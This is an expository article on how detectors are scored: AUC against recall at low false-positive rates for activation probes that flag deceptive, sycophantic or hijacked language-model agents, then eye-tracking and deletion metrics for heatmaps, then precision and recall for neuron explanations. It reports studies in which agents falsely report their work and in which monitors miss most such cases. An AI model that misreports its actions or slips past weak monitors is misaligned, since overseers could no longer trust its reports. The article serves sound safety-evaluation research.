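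Bajwa and Poesio reused that training design on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained probes for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and for high-stakes situations. For each probe, they reported AUC and recall at a 1% false positive rate. The selection below includes three methods: the difference between the two classes' average activations, logistic regression, and an "attention" probe that learns which words to weigh most.

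| Probe | Test data | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, difference of means | Like the training data | 0.962 | 0.398 |
| High stakes, logistic regression on the last word | Like the training data | 0.968 | 0.684 |
| High stakes, attention | Like the training data | 0.996 | 0.944 |
| High stakes, attention | Real conversations | 0.755 | 0.073 |
| Sycophancy, difference of means on the last word | New topic (arithmetic) | 0.879 | 0.200 |
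| Sycophancy, attention | New topic (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.050 |
| Deception, logistic regression averaged over words | Role-play | 0.706 | 0.078 |

The first two probes have almost the same AUC, but one catches 40% of high-stakes cases and the other catches 68%. When the attention probe moves from synthetic prompts to real conversations, it loses a quarter of its AUC and more than nine tenths of its recall.

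Bajwa and Poesio nevertheless use AUC as their main metric. They argue that ranking is what matters in monitoring and that no single threshold works across methods or datasets. The lack of a common threshold is a real difficulty. But if reviewers start with the highest score and work down until they run out of time, only the top of the ranking affects what they find, and AUC gives the bottom just as much weight.

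Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found a wider gap. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and checked the agents' reports against what had happened. They replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through an open model whose activations they could read, and trained a probe to recognise false claims. The probe's AUC was 0.979, which would mean a recall of about 71% at a 1% false positive rate if its scores for honest and deceptive runs were normally distributed with equal variance. At that rate, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs (19%). It caught 21 at a 2% false positive rate and all 37 at 5%.

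These percentages are rough because there were so few runs. Recall is measured per run, but the false positive rate is per turn. Runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest runs with at least one false alarm could be higher than 1%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an even starker case. A monitor that predicted whether an agent was about to carry out a planted instruction had an AUC of 0.922, but it detected none of 38 cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. This was partly because Gao chose the threshold on separate data and it turned out too strict, since it produced no false alarms either. The AUC also describes single attempts, while each of the 38 cases groups up to ten attempts at one task. The result is therefore evidence about the threshold as much as about the ranking. Under the same 5% limit, Gao's monitors for high-stakes requests and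 for upcoming refusals caught 64% and 72% of cases, with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935.

### Which harmless cases?

AUC depends on the harmless cases in the test as much as on the bad ones. Radiologists learned to choose the harmless cases carefully, and *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists' performance by visual search task* repeats the field's advice that the decisions in an ROC study should be of "borderline difficulty". Easy harmless cases raise the score because the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each kind of harmless case, weighted by each kind's share. A detector that scores 0.70 against hard cases and 1.00 against easy ones gets 0.97 if nine tenths of the harmless cases are easy.

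A probe can pass Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' comparison with unrelated transcripts by recognising the topic. But most of what a deployed monitor reads will be unrelated to deception, so estimating a realistic false positive rate requires such transcripts too. A test can report results for the two kinds of transcript separately, as Abbasi and colleagues did. Their detector flagged 12% of ordinary runs and 39% of the benchmark's "hard negatives". At a 2% base rate, its precision was 11.7% against ordinary runs alone and 3.9% against hard negatives alone.

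Harmless cases can also differ from bad ones for reasons unrelated to behaviour. A detector that read the full text of each run scored an AUC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark. The programs that generated the benchmark's data used different templates for different categories. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training runs and 5% of the hijacked ones. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, the same detector scored 0.520, about the same as guessing.

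Retraining the detector on AgentDojo raised its AUC there to 0.996, but a rule that searched for five fixed phrases scored 0.998. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor trained on neither benchmark, reached 0.930 on AgentDojo, so the task is feasible. But when it runs on an open model with its standard decision rule, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct at a 2% base rate.

### Scoring only the usable part of the curve

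Recall at a fixed false positive rate is a more direct answer to the operator's question than AUC, and some studies now report both. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) does so for an honesty benchmark, on the grounds that recall at a fixed rate can matter more where monitoring is costly. This metric also rests on assumptions, including what counts as one case. If a monitor checks ten steps of a task and has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

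Showing that a detector has a low false positive rate also takes many harmless examples. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent harmless cases. The true false positive rate would exceed a limit α only if all *m* cases scored below the level that a share α of harmless cases exceed, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. Gao requires this probability to be at most 5%. That takes 59 cases for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The largest test set that Bajwa and Poesio used has 2,984 examples, too few to certify a threshold for the million-transcript example.

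Even having enough cases does not help if the deployment data differ from them. In Gao's agent test, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20%.

Partial AUC averages recall over a chosen range of false positive rates, such as 0 to 10%. It relies less on a single threshold, but somebody has to justify the range. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to maximise partial AUC over that range. Its full AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. Choosing by full AUC would have kept the monitor that did worse at that limit. But a version aimed at the 5% limit lowered recall from 72% to 57%. Gao had also seen the test results beforehand, so the experiment is weak evidence for training on partial AUC, though it does show that the two metrics can disagree.

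### Are precision-recall curves better for rare cases?

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued that ROC plots can mislead when harmless cases far outnumber bad ones, because readers misinterpret a high specificity. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) replied that this view rests on a misreading of the difference between the two plots, and that ROC curves work well on imbalanced data.

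The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) changes with the base rate, which is helpful if the test has the same base rate as deployment and confusing if it does not. For example, the hijacking detector with an AUC of 0.879 had an AUPRC of 0.523 when 10% of runs were hijacked and 0.156 when 1% were.

A detector that scores at random has an AUPRC about equal to the base rate, so *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for faulty tool calls, divides AUPRC by the base rate to compare models. A random detector then gets about 1 at any base rate, but other detectors' results still depend on the base rate. The hijacking detector would get 5.2 at a base rate of 10% and 15.6 at 1%, making it look three times better when attacks are rarer.

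*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) weight mistakes differently. Suppose cases are listed from highest score to lowest, and a harmless case sits just above a bad one. Swapping the two raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises AUPRC more near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a team that reviews the highest scores first and mainly wants to avoid false alarms. If misses are the greater worry, mistakes near the bottom matter more, however rare the bad cases are.

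AUPRC can also favour groups where bad cases are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made whichever change to the scores most improved the overall AUPRC. The 5% group gained much more, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the 1% group's AUC fell. A company that monitors coding agents and customer-service chats with one detector could face the same problem.

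*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus, points out that neither area under the curve shows the workload that false alarms create.

A system can decline to answer when a detector flags a likely hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) therefore adds the area under the rejection-accuracy curve, which shows how accurate the remaining answers are as the system rejects more of the doubtful ones. This area gives every rejection rate equal weight and includes no penalty for refusing to answer. It also depends on the model's own accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time, rejecting answers at random already gives an area of about 0.90. The paper addresses this dependence by also reporting a ratio that compares the detector with both random and perfect rejection.

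### Hand's objection and the cost of errors

The most direct way to choose a threshold is to weigh the harm of missing a bad transcript against the burden of reviewing a false alarm. In the million-transcript example, the looser threshold catches about 50 more bad transcripts than the strict one and raises about 9,900 more false alarms. The looser threshold is better if catching one bad transcript is worth more than about 200 needless reviews. This calculation requires knowing the base rate of bad transcripts and how many needless reviews one catch is worth, and safety teams may not know either.

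Hand argued that AUC builds in its own assumptions about how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, and that these assumptions differ between detectors. For any ratio between the two harms, some threshold minimises the total harm, so averaging over thresholds also averages over ratios. AUC gives more weight to thresholds where many of the detector's scores lie, and two detectors can have differently distributed scores. One detector's AUC may then mostly reflect cases where a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and another's cases where it is twice as harmful. Hand considers this incoherent, because the harm from a missed case does not depend on which detector missed it.

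Hand's alternative, the H measure, applies the same distribution of cost ratios to every detector. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) later changed the default distribution to suit very unbalanced data.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from assuming that users always pick the best threshold. They instead let the score of a randomly chosen case serve as the threshold, and average evenly over cost ratios that already take the base rate into account. The expected loss is then

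$$\frac{1-\text{AUC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4},$$

which treats all detectors alike. Even a perfect ranking loses 1/4, because many random thresholds are bad ones. For users who do choose the best threshold, they recommend the area under a cost curve, which plots the lowest achievable loss against the cost ratio and base rate combined.

The reply shows that AUC is not incoherent, but this is of little use to a safety team, which would not pick a threshold at random. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later gave the more practical advice to first ask what the user will know when setting the threshold, and then compare detectors by their expected loss when it is set using that information.

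### When AUC is the right choice

Nobody in this dispute objects to AUC as a measure of ranking, and some research questions are about ranking. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it to measure how well a model's internal states separate lies from truths, and leaves strict false positive limits to later work. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* uses it to compare models that make errors at different rates, where a metric that changed with the base rate would mix differences in error rate with differences in detection. AUC is also a sensible choice for small test sets. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception tests has only 27 honest examples, too few to measure a 1% false positive rate.

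AUC is more useful for rejecting a detector than for approving one. A detector that catches 90% of bad cases at a 1% false positive rate must have an AUC of at least 0.89, because its recall cannot fall below 90% over the remaining 99% of the false positive range. A team that needs that performance can reject a detector with an AUC of 0.75 without further testing, but it still has to test one with an AUC of 0.99 at the threshold it would use.

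## Can eye-tracking scores judge whether a heatmap explains a model?

A heatmap is a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. A hospital might use one to check that a cancer detector responds to tumours and not to a label in the corner of the slide. Some researchers grade heatmaps with AUC and related metrics from eye-tracking research, where these metrics measure how well a map predicts where people look. The scores depend heavily on where a map puts its weight and how smooth it is, so a heatmap can score well without showing what the classifier used.

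Eye-tracking research and explainable AI both call their maps "saliency maps", which made the metrics easy to borrow. In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) trace the term to the idea that the human brain keeps a map of how much each place in a scene stands out in brightness, colour or orientation. Programs that imitated this map came to be used to predict fixations, the points where the eye comes to rest, and the term now covers any map that predicts them. In explainable AI, a saliency map is a heatmap that gives each pixel a value for its influence on a classifier's output. Researchers can use eye movements to check a prediction about gaze, but not to check a heatmap, because a classifier may rely on pixels that nobody looks at.

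### How the fixation metrics work

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compared eight metrics on MIT300, a benchmark of 300 photographs. Thirty-nine people looked at each photograph for two seconds, without being given a task, while an eye tracker recorded their fixations.

Three versions of AUC score a map as a detector of fixated pixels. Each gives the probability that a fixated pixel has a higher value than a "negative" pixel, and they differ only in where the negatives come from. Two other metrics compare the fixated pixels with something other than negatives.

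| Metric | What it compares fixated pixels with |
|---|---|
| AUC-Judd | Every pixel that nobody fixated |
| AUC-Borji | A random sample of pixels from the whole image |
| Shuffled AUC | Places that people fixated on other images |
| Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) | The map's own average value |
| Information gain | A baseline map, usually a blob in the centre |

For *N* fixated pixels *x*₁ to *x*_N, the last two are

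$$\text{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_i)-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{IG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{\epsilon+P(x_i)}{\epsilon+B(x_i)},$$

where *P* is the map, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over the whole image, *B* is the baseline map and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Information gain treats both maps as probability distributions and gives a result in bits per fixation.

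Suppose a map gives the value 1 to a tenth of the image and 0 to the rest, and half of all fixations land in the marked part. AUC-Judd is about 0.70, because the marked part contains 50% of the fixations and about 10% of the other pixels. The map has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so each fixation inside the marked part adds 3 to the NSS total and each one outside subtracts 0.33, for an average of 1.33. Information gain penalizes fixations outside the marked part much more heavily. In an image of a million pixels with an evenly spread baseline, each fixation inside adds about 3 bits, but each one outside subtracts about 30 because the map assigned zero probability there.

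### A blob in the middle of the picture

People look at the centre of a photograph more than at its edges. Photographers tend to put their subject there, and people in laboratories tend to look towards the middle of the screen. To measure how much this helps a map's score, Bylinskii and colleagues scored a blurred blob in the centre, the same for every photograph, along with several other simple maps.

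| Map | AUC-Judd | Shuffled AUC | NSS | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for very many observers | 0.92 | 0.81 | 3.29 | 2.50 |
| One observer's fixations | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.65 | −8.49 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Fixations from another image | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −6.90 |
| The same value everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.24 |

On AUC-Judd, the blob scores almost as well as one real person's fixations used to predict everyone else's. A map can therefore earn a high score from position alone. Some explanations of features in text models can too. The blob's score drops to 0.51 on shuffled AUC, because that metric's negatives cluster in the centre, as the fixations do. On information gain, the blob scores exactly 0 because it is the baseline, but the real observer scores far below a map with no information. One person's fixations leave most of the image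 at zero, so the score falls by many bits at every place where only other people looked.

Shuffled AUC also overcorrects for centre bias. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (Jia and Bruce, 2020) points out that its negatives lie near the centre even when the object of interest is there too, so a map loses points for correctly marking a central object and gains them for favouring the edges. In one of the paper's examples, people had looked near the centre, but a prediction near the edge still scored 0.54, better than chance. Jia and Bruce proposed taking negatives from the images whose fixations least resemble those on the image being scored. This lowered the wrong prediction's score to 0.38, but on the Toronto photograph set it raised the central blob's score from 0.52 under shuffled AUC to 0.61.

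Kümmerer and colleagues proved more generally that no single map can do best on every metric, even if its maker knows the exact probability that a person will look at each pixel. The best map for AUC is that probability map. For shuffled AUC, it is the same map divided by the average over all images, and for correlation it is a blurred copy. They propose publishing the probabilities and deriving a separate map for each metric. A classifier's heatmap has no such probabilities to derive maps from, so if it scores well on one metric and poorly on another, the reason may be its format rather than its content.

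### Scoring heatmaps without any eyes

Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, used fixation metrics in a study with no gaze data. They wanted to know which of eight heatmap methods to trust for networks that detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. Nobody has a correct heatmap for such a network, so they took reference maps from a ProtoPNet, a network designed to show its reasoning. A ProtoPNet learns prototypes, which are pieces of training images typical of benign or malignant tissue, and classifies a new image by how closely its parts resemble them. For each prototype, it produces a map showing where the resemblance is strongest.

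They trained three ordinary networks and three ProtoPNets on PatchCamelyon, a collection of 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue. They compared each method's heatmaps with reference maps for four prototypes, using eight metrics from gaze prediction and two general measures of error. They ranked the methods from 1 (closest to the reference) to 8 on each metric and averaged the ranks. The table shows the range of average ranks across the four prototypes for the two methods that ranked closest and the two that ranked farthest.

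| Method | How it works | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Averages heatmaps over noisy copies of the image | 2.2–3.1 | 2.9–5.0 | 3.0–3.5 |
| Occlusion | Covers one region at a time and records the drop in confidence | 3.1–3.9 | 1.8–4.8 | 2.2–3.2 |
| Deconvolution | Traces activations back to the pixels | 6.2 | 3.6–4.5 | 3.7–4.5 |
| LIME | Fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered images | 5.6–6.2 | 6.1–7.2 | 4.2–5.9 |

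Amorim and colleagues conclude that Deconvolution had consistently low overlap with the reference, but that is true only for DenseNet121. On the two ResNets, its rank was never worse than 4.5, the average for all eight methods.

The larger problem is that the ranks are hard to interpret. In eye tracking, fixations are recorded from many people, and the agreement between two groups of people shows how high a score can reasonably go. Amorim and colleagues made their "fixations" by keeping the pixels of the ProtoPNet's map that were above a threshold, so a different threshold would produce different "fixations" from the same map. They also had only one map to draw from, so they couldn't measure agreement between observers to find out what a good score would be.

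That observer is also a different network from the one under study. Amorim and colleagues checked how often the two networks in each pair gave the same answer, and found that they did for 95% to 97% of images. But two networks can reach the same answer from different evidence, and a perfectly accurate heatmap of the ordinary network would then score lower. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared heatmaps from a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches. The two networks' heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.74 on photographs of birds but only 0.22 on chest X-rays, although the networks' accuracy on the X-rays differed by less than three percentage points. Some of that gap may come from the heatmap methods, which also differed.

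Unlike gaze data, heatmaps can contain negative values. Several of the eight methods mark evidence for malignancy as positive and evidence against it as negative. AUC ranks pixels by value, so it ranks strong evidence against malignancy below pixels that had no effect. Other methods in the study produced only absolute values, so strong evidence of either kind ranks at the top. Stefani and colleagues had the same problem with one of their methods and set its negative values to zero, which they acknowledge limits the comparison to evidence for the predicted class.

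Some methods also gain an advantage from producing smooth heatmaps. The ProtoPNet's maps are low-resolution and become blurry when enlarged to the size of the image. SmoothGrad smooths its heatmaps by design, and Occlusion works on whole regions. Amorim and colleagues name this smoothness as a possible reason for their result. They could have tested it by blurring all the heatmaps equally before scoring them. Bylinskii and colleagues had already found that histogram intersection, one of the borrowed metrics, drops sharply when two maps mark the same spot with different amounts of blur.

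PatchCamelyon also makes it risky to correct for centre bias. Each image is 96 × 96 pixels, but its label depends only on whether the central 32 × 32 pixels contain tumour tissue. A correct heatmap will therefore often favour the centre, and shuffled AUC, one of the ten metrics, penalises it for doing so. However, a plain central blob could score well on the uncorrected metrics if the reference maps also favour the centre. The study did not include such a blob for comparison.

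Finally, Amorim and colleagues tested for statistical significance as if the ten metrics were ten separate experiments. For *k* methods and *N* independent experiments, the Nemenyi test counts two average ranks as different if the gap between them exceeds

$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where *q* is about 3.03 for eight methods at the 5% level. With *N* = 10, the required gap is 3.32, but the paper uses 2.949. It reports that SmoothGrad differed significantly from both Deconvolution and LIME on all four DenseNet121 prototypes. For two of those prototypes the gaps were only 3.2 and 3.1, so they fall short under the standard formula.

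The metrics are also far from independent. AUC-Borji approximates AUC-Judd. Bylinskii and colleagues found that five fixation metrics, four of which Amorim and colleagues used, ranked gaze models in similar orders, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. If the ten metrics counted as five independent experiments, the required gap would be 4.7. No difference on DenseNet121 would reach it, though Occlusion would still beat LIME on ResNet152 for three of the four prototypes. Adding images would not reduce the required gap, because the test uses only each method's average on each metric.

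Amorim and colleagues had a good reason to try this approach, since the usual alternative was to judge heatmaps by eye. But the formulas only measure how well two maps coincide. The data support the claim that Occlusion and SmoothGrad usually resembled these ProtoPNet maps more than LIME did, but they don't show whether Occlusion and SmoothGrad describe the ordinary networks better.

### Comparing heatmaps with real gaze

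Other studies use real eye-tracking data as the reference. The main worry is then again that a metric may reward looking at the centre of the image. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tested a classifier that sees only a small part of an image at a time and chooses where to look next, comparing its choices with human gaze on 9,116 small pictures of objects. A policy of always looking at the centre scored an AUC of 0.65 and an NSS of 1.15. The versions of the classifier listed in the paper scored between 0.65 and 0.69 on AUC, but all did much worse than the centre policy on NSS, scoring between 0.29 and 0.44.

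Pan and colleagues then built a score that subtracts the centre policy's result and adds a small bonus for human-like movement. The version that scored as most human-like classified 58.5% of the pictures correctly, while the most accurate version classified 65.3% correctly but had a much lower gaze score.

Few studies of heatmaps report such a baseline. In *VISTA*, Harshit and Tasdizen (2024) recorded people's gaze while describing pictures aloud, and compared it with heatmaps from nine models that link images to text. AUC-Borji ranged from 0.49 to 0.67. After looking through the data, they decided it had no centre bias and did not correct for it. Scoring a central blob would have shown whether they were right. Only one person viewed each picture, so the data also can't show how well one person's gaze predicts another's. In a 2023 study of chest X-rays that Harshit and Tasdizen mention, Lanfredi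 and colleagues did make this comparison. Some heatmaps were as similar to a radiologist's gaze as other radiologists' gaze was.

Stefani and colleagues compared heatmaps with gaze on birds, faces and chest X-rays, and their results tables have no baseline either. Their metrics include Jensen-Shannon similarity, which measures how much two distributions overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ordinary correlation between the heatmap and the gaze map. On the X-rays, the metrics gave very different impressions of how well the two maps matched.

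| Network and heatmap method | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, all layers trained | 0.48 | 0.16 | 81.3% |
| Vision transformer, only the output stage trained | 0.65 | −0.04 | 73.8% |
| ResNet-50 with ScoreCAM | 0.74 | 0.35 | 78.5% |
| Vision Mamba | 0.82 | −0.01 | 63.6% |

Vision Mamba, a network that reads image patches in sequence, had the highest overlap with gaze and the lowest accuracy. Stefani and colleagues interpret its heatmaps as marking the right regions but not how strongly to weight them. The heatmaps may instead be close to uniform. A heatmap with the same value everywhere points to nothing, yet it has an overlap of 0.69 with a gaze map that covers half of an image evenly and leaves the other half blank. When gaze is spread out, such a heatmap would produce high overlap with no correlation. Including a uniform map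 in the table would have shown how much of Vision Mamba's 0.82 overlap this explains.

The two vision transformers raise the same issue. Keeping most of the layers frozen during training raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.65, and Stefani and colleagues suggest that freezing could make explanations more meaningful. But accuracy fell by more than seven points, and the correlation with gaze fell from 0.16 to slightly below zero. Someone who saw only the correlations would conclude that freezing the layers made the heatmaps less human-like.

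*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) used a better control. It trained a vision transformer to make its attention maps more like human fixation maps, using 10,000 photographs from the SALICON dataset. SALICON's "fixations" are mouse movements, which are cheaper to collect than gaze. A control model got the same training, except that each photograph was paired with the fixation map of a different one. The mismatched maps are still concentrated near the centre, so a model could learn that general pattern from them but not where people look in a particular photograph. The model trained on the correct maps beat both the control and the original model on all five metrics, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs did not change.

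The same procedure failed on ResNet-50. Its AUC-Judd fell from 0.74 to 0.58 and its accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

The successful case also shows how gaze scores can mislead. Training penalised any change in the transformer's final summary of the image, which determines its answer. Knights could therefore make the attention maps more human-like while barely changing the model's answers. A company that wanted reassuring heatmaps could do the same, and a higher gaze score would not show that the model had begun to reach its answers as people do.

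### Plausible to people or faithful to the model?

A heatmap is plausible if it matches what people expect or look at, and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. Arguably, plausibility should come first, because heatmaps exist for people to read. A heatmap that a radiologist can't understand is no use to them, even if it is faithful. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, make the weaker claim that plausibility matters as much as faithfulness, and add that a heatmap that is not strictly faithful may still give users insight.

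The case for faithfulness is strongest when a model relies on something that people ignore. If a cancer detector has learned to read the label on the slide, a faithful heatmap marks the label and gets a poor eye-tracking score, while a heatmap that marks the tumour scores well but hides the fault. Safety checks exist to find such faults, so a metric that scores the second heatmap higher would do harm.

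A model's heatmap can also differ from where people look even when the model works well. In the study by Stefani and colleagues, people looking at faces fixated mostly on the nose and around the eyes, while the convolutional network's heatmaps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. The network still recognised 96% of facial expressions, so its heatmaps may have accurately shown a different method that works.

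Gaze is an imperfect record even of what people use. Stefani and colleagues suggest that viewers look at the middle of a face because this lets them take in the whole face at once, so the pixels they fixate on need not be the ones that reveal the expression. Gaze also depends on who is looking and why. Their bird data came from 25 people with no special knowledge of birds, their X-ray data from a single radiologist, and their face data from viewers who had no task. They say they are measuring the difference between human gaze and model attention, and that a closer match does not make a model better.

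Gaze scores are therefore suited to questions about readers, such as whether a radiologist will find a heatmap natural. Even for those questions, testing whether the heatmap helps radiologists catch more of the model's mistakes would be more convincing. Answering questions about the model requires changing the input and seeing how the model responds.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test removes pixels from an image, starting with the most important according to the heatmap, and records the model's confidence in its original answer after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. Suppose an image has four equal parts and the model starts with a confidence of 0.9. If removing the parts in the heatmap's order lowers confidence to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area is 0.275. If removing them in reverse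 order lowers it to 0.85, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the area is 0.71. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

Papers call these areas "deletion AUC" and "insertion AUC", but they are not areas under ROC curves. They involve no positive or negative cases, and 0.5 is not the chance level. A confident model can produce a large insertion area even with a mediocre heatmap, so the areas can be used to compare heatmaps only when the model and images are the same.

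Ayyar and colleagues measured both plausibility and faithfulness for seven heatmap methods on a vision transformer. They used gaze data from people trying to identify the architectural style of Mexican buildings in 284 photographs, and SALICON's mouse-tracking data for another 1,000 photographs. On the buildings, their own method, RFEM-Class, scored best on both plausibility (an AUC-Judd of 0.81) and faithfulness (the areas under the insertion and deletion curves).

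On SALICON, different methods had the best eye-tracking and deletion scores. AttnLRP, which traces a model's output back through its layers, had an AUC-Judd of 0.49, no better than guessing, but the best (lowest) deletion area of the seven methods, at 0.312. RFEM-Class had the highest AUC-Judd, 0.61, and a deletion area of 0.321. The difference in deletion area is tiny compared with the variation between images, and the insertion areas were almost identical for all seven methods, between 0.515 and 0.518.

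The SALICON gaze scores also look inconsistent. AttnLRP's heatmaps had a correlation of 0.67 with the human maps but an NSS slightly below zero. Bylinskii and colleagues describe NSS as a close relative of correlation, and the two normally rank maps almost identically. The study may have prepared its two forms of human data differently, so its SALICON scores are weak evidence about which method's heatmaps are more plausible.

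A more basic weakness of deletion is that it tests the model on images unlike any it saw in training. When black squares cover part of a bird photograph, confidence may fall because the squares look strange or their edges resemble some other object, rather than because information about the bird is missing. Developers can fill the deleted areas with blur, an average colour or realistic texture, but each choice can change the result. They can also retrain the network on altered images, but then they are testing a new network.

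The deletion test can also miss redundant evidence. If a model can identify a bird from either its beak or its wing, removing the beak barely lowers the model's confidence, so a heatmap that correctly marks the beak appears wrong. The test favors occlusion, because occlusion makes its heatmaps in almost the same way, by covering regions and measuring the drop in confidence.

One improvement is to run deletion twice, starting once with the most important pixels and once with the least important, and to score the difference. Both runs damage the image, so taking the difference cancels some of the effect of the damage. Ayyar and colleagues used this version on 5,000 ordinary photographs and their other two collections, and included two content-free maps. A random map scored close to zero on all three collections. A map that marked only the centre scored 1.26 on the ordinary photographs, compared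 with 8.69 for AttnLRP and 8.33 for RFEM-Class. On both the buildings and SALICON, one of the five established methods scored below the centre map. The gaze scores for the same heatmaps had no such baseline, so they could not be used to tell whether a method did worse than the centre map.

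## Do precision, recall and other search-engine scores find the right explanation?

Researchers write short text explanations for single parts of a network, such as "this neuron responds to pets" or "this feature responds to harmful requests". They often grade these explanations with precision, recall and related scores from information retrieval. Recall alone can give a perfect score to an explanation that is far too broad, and precision alone can give one to an explanation that is too narrow. Scores that penalize both errors do better, but they can't show how a neuron affects the model's output. Citations in AI-written answers have a similar problem, because a source can support a statement that the model did not take from it.

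### Where search researchers get their labels

Precision and recall need labels, called relevance judgments, that show which documents a search should find. The usual way to produce them goes back to the Cranfield indexing experiments, which Cyril Cleverdon ran in the 1960s. According to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), the method uses a fixed collection of documents and a fixed set of questions, and assumes that every document is labeled relevant or not relevant to every question.

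Nobody can judge millions of documents, so TREC's organisers use pooling, in which people judge only the top results from many search systems. Most measures then count unjudged documents as irrelevant, according to *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021). This works if the systems are varied and each is designed to rank relevant documents first. When the systems miss relevant documents, the measured recall is wrong, as *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) notes, and later systems face the penalty that Powers described.

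Researchers can test the assumption by judging more documents. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) did this for an old collection after modern neural systems had searched it. The assessors found 158 more relevant documents, but none for 18 of the topics.

### A neuron as a search engine

A neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every input to the network. To test an explanation of a neuron with search-engine scores, researchers need a counterpart for each part of a search experiment.

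| Search experiment | Test of a neuron's explanation |
|---|---|
| Query | The explanation, such as "pets" |
| Document collection | A fixed set of images or texts |
| Relevance judgments | Labels showing which inputs contain pets |
| Documents returned | Inputs that strongly activate the neuron |

The most common human study shows raters the inputs that activate a neuron most and asks whether the explanation fits them. A search researcher would call the result precision, the share of returned items that are relevant. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls it recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation, because it treats the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron will activate. Precision is then the share of fitting inputs that activate the neuron. Papers in this field use both conventions, so readers have to check which one each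 paper follows.

Judging only the top results makes sense for a search engine because users seldom read further. But an explanation of a neuron covers all inputs, including those that no rater saw. In some newer studies, researchers generate pictures from the explanation and compare the neuron's response to them with its response to an ordinary dataset. They count every picture in the dataset as lacking the concept, although some contain it. Search-engine evaluators who use pooling similarly count unjudged documents as irrelevant, but only after many systems have searched for relevant ones.

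### The neuron for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron activates on the first three. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
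|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't separate "pet" from "animal", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, and precision can't separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Of these three metrics, only IoU gives "pet" alone the top score. F1 would do the same, since it equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU) and so always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU.

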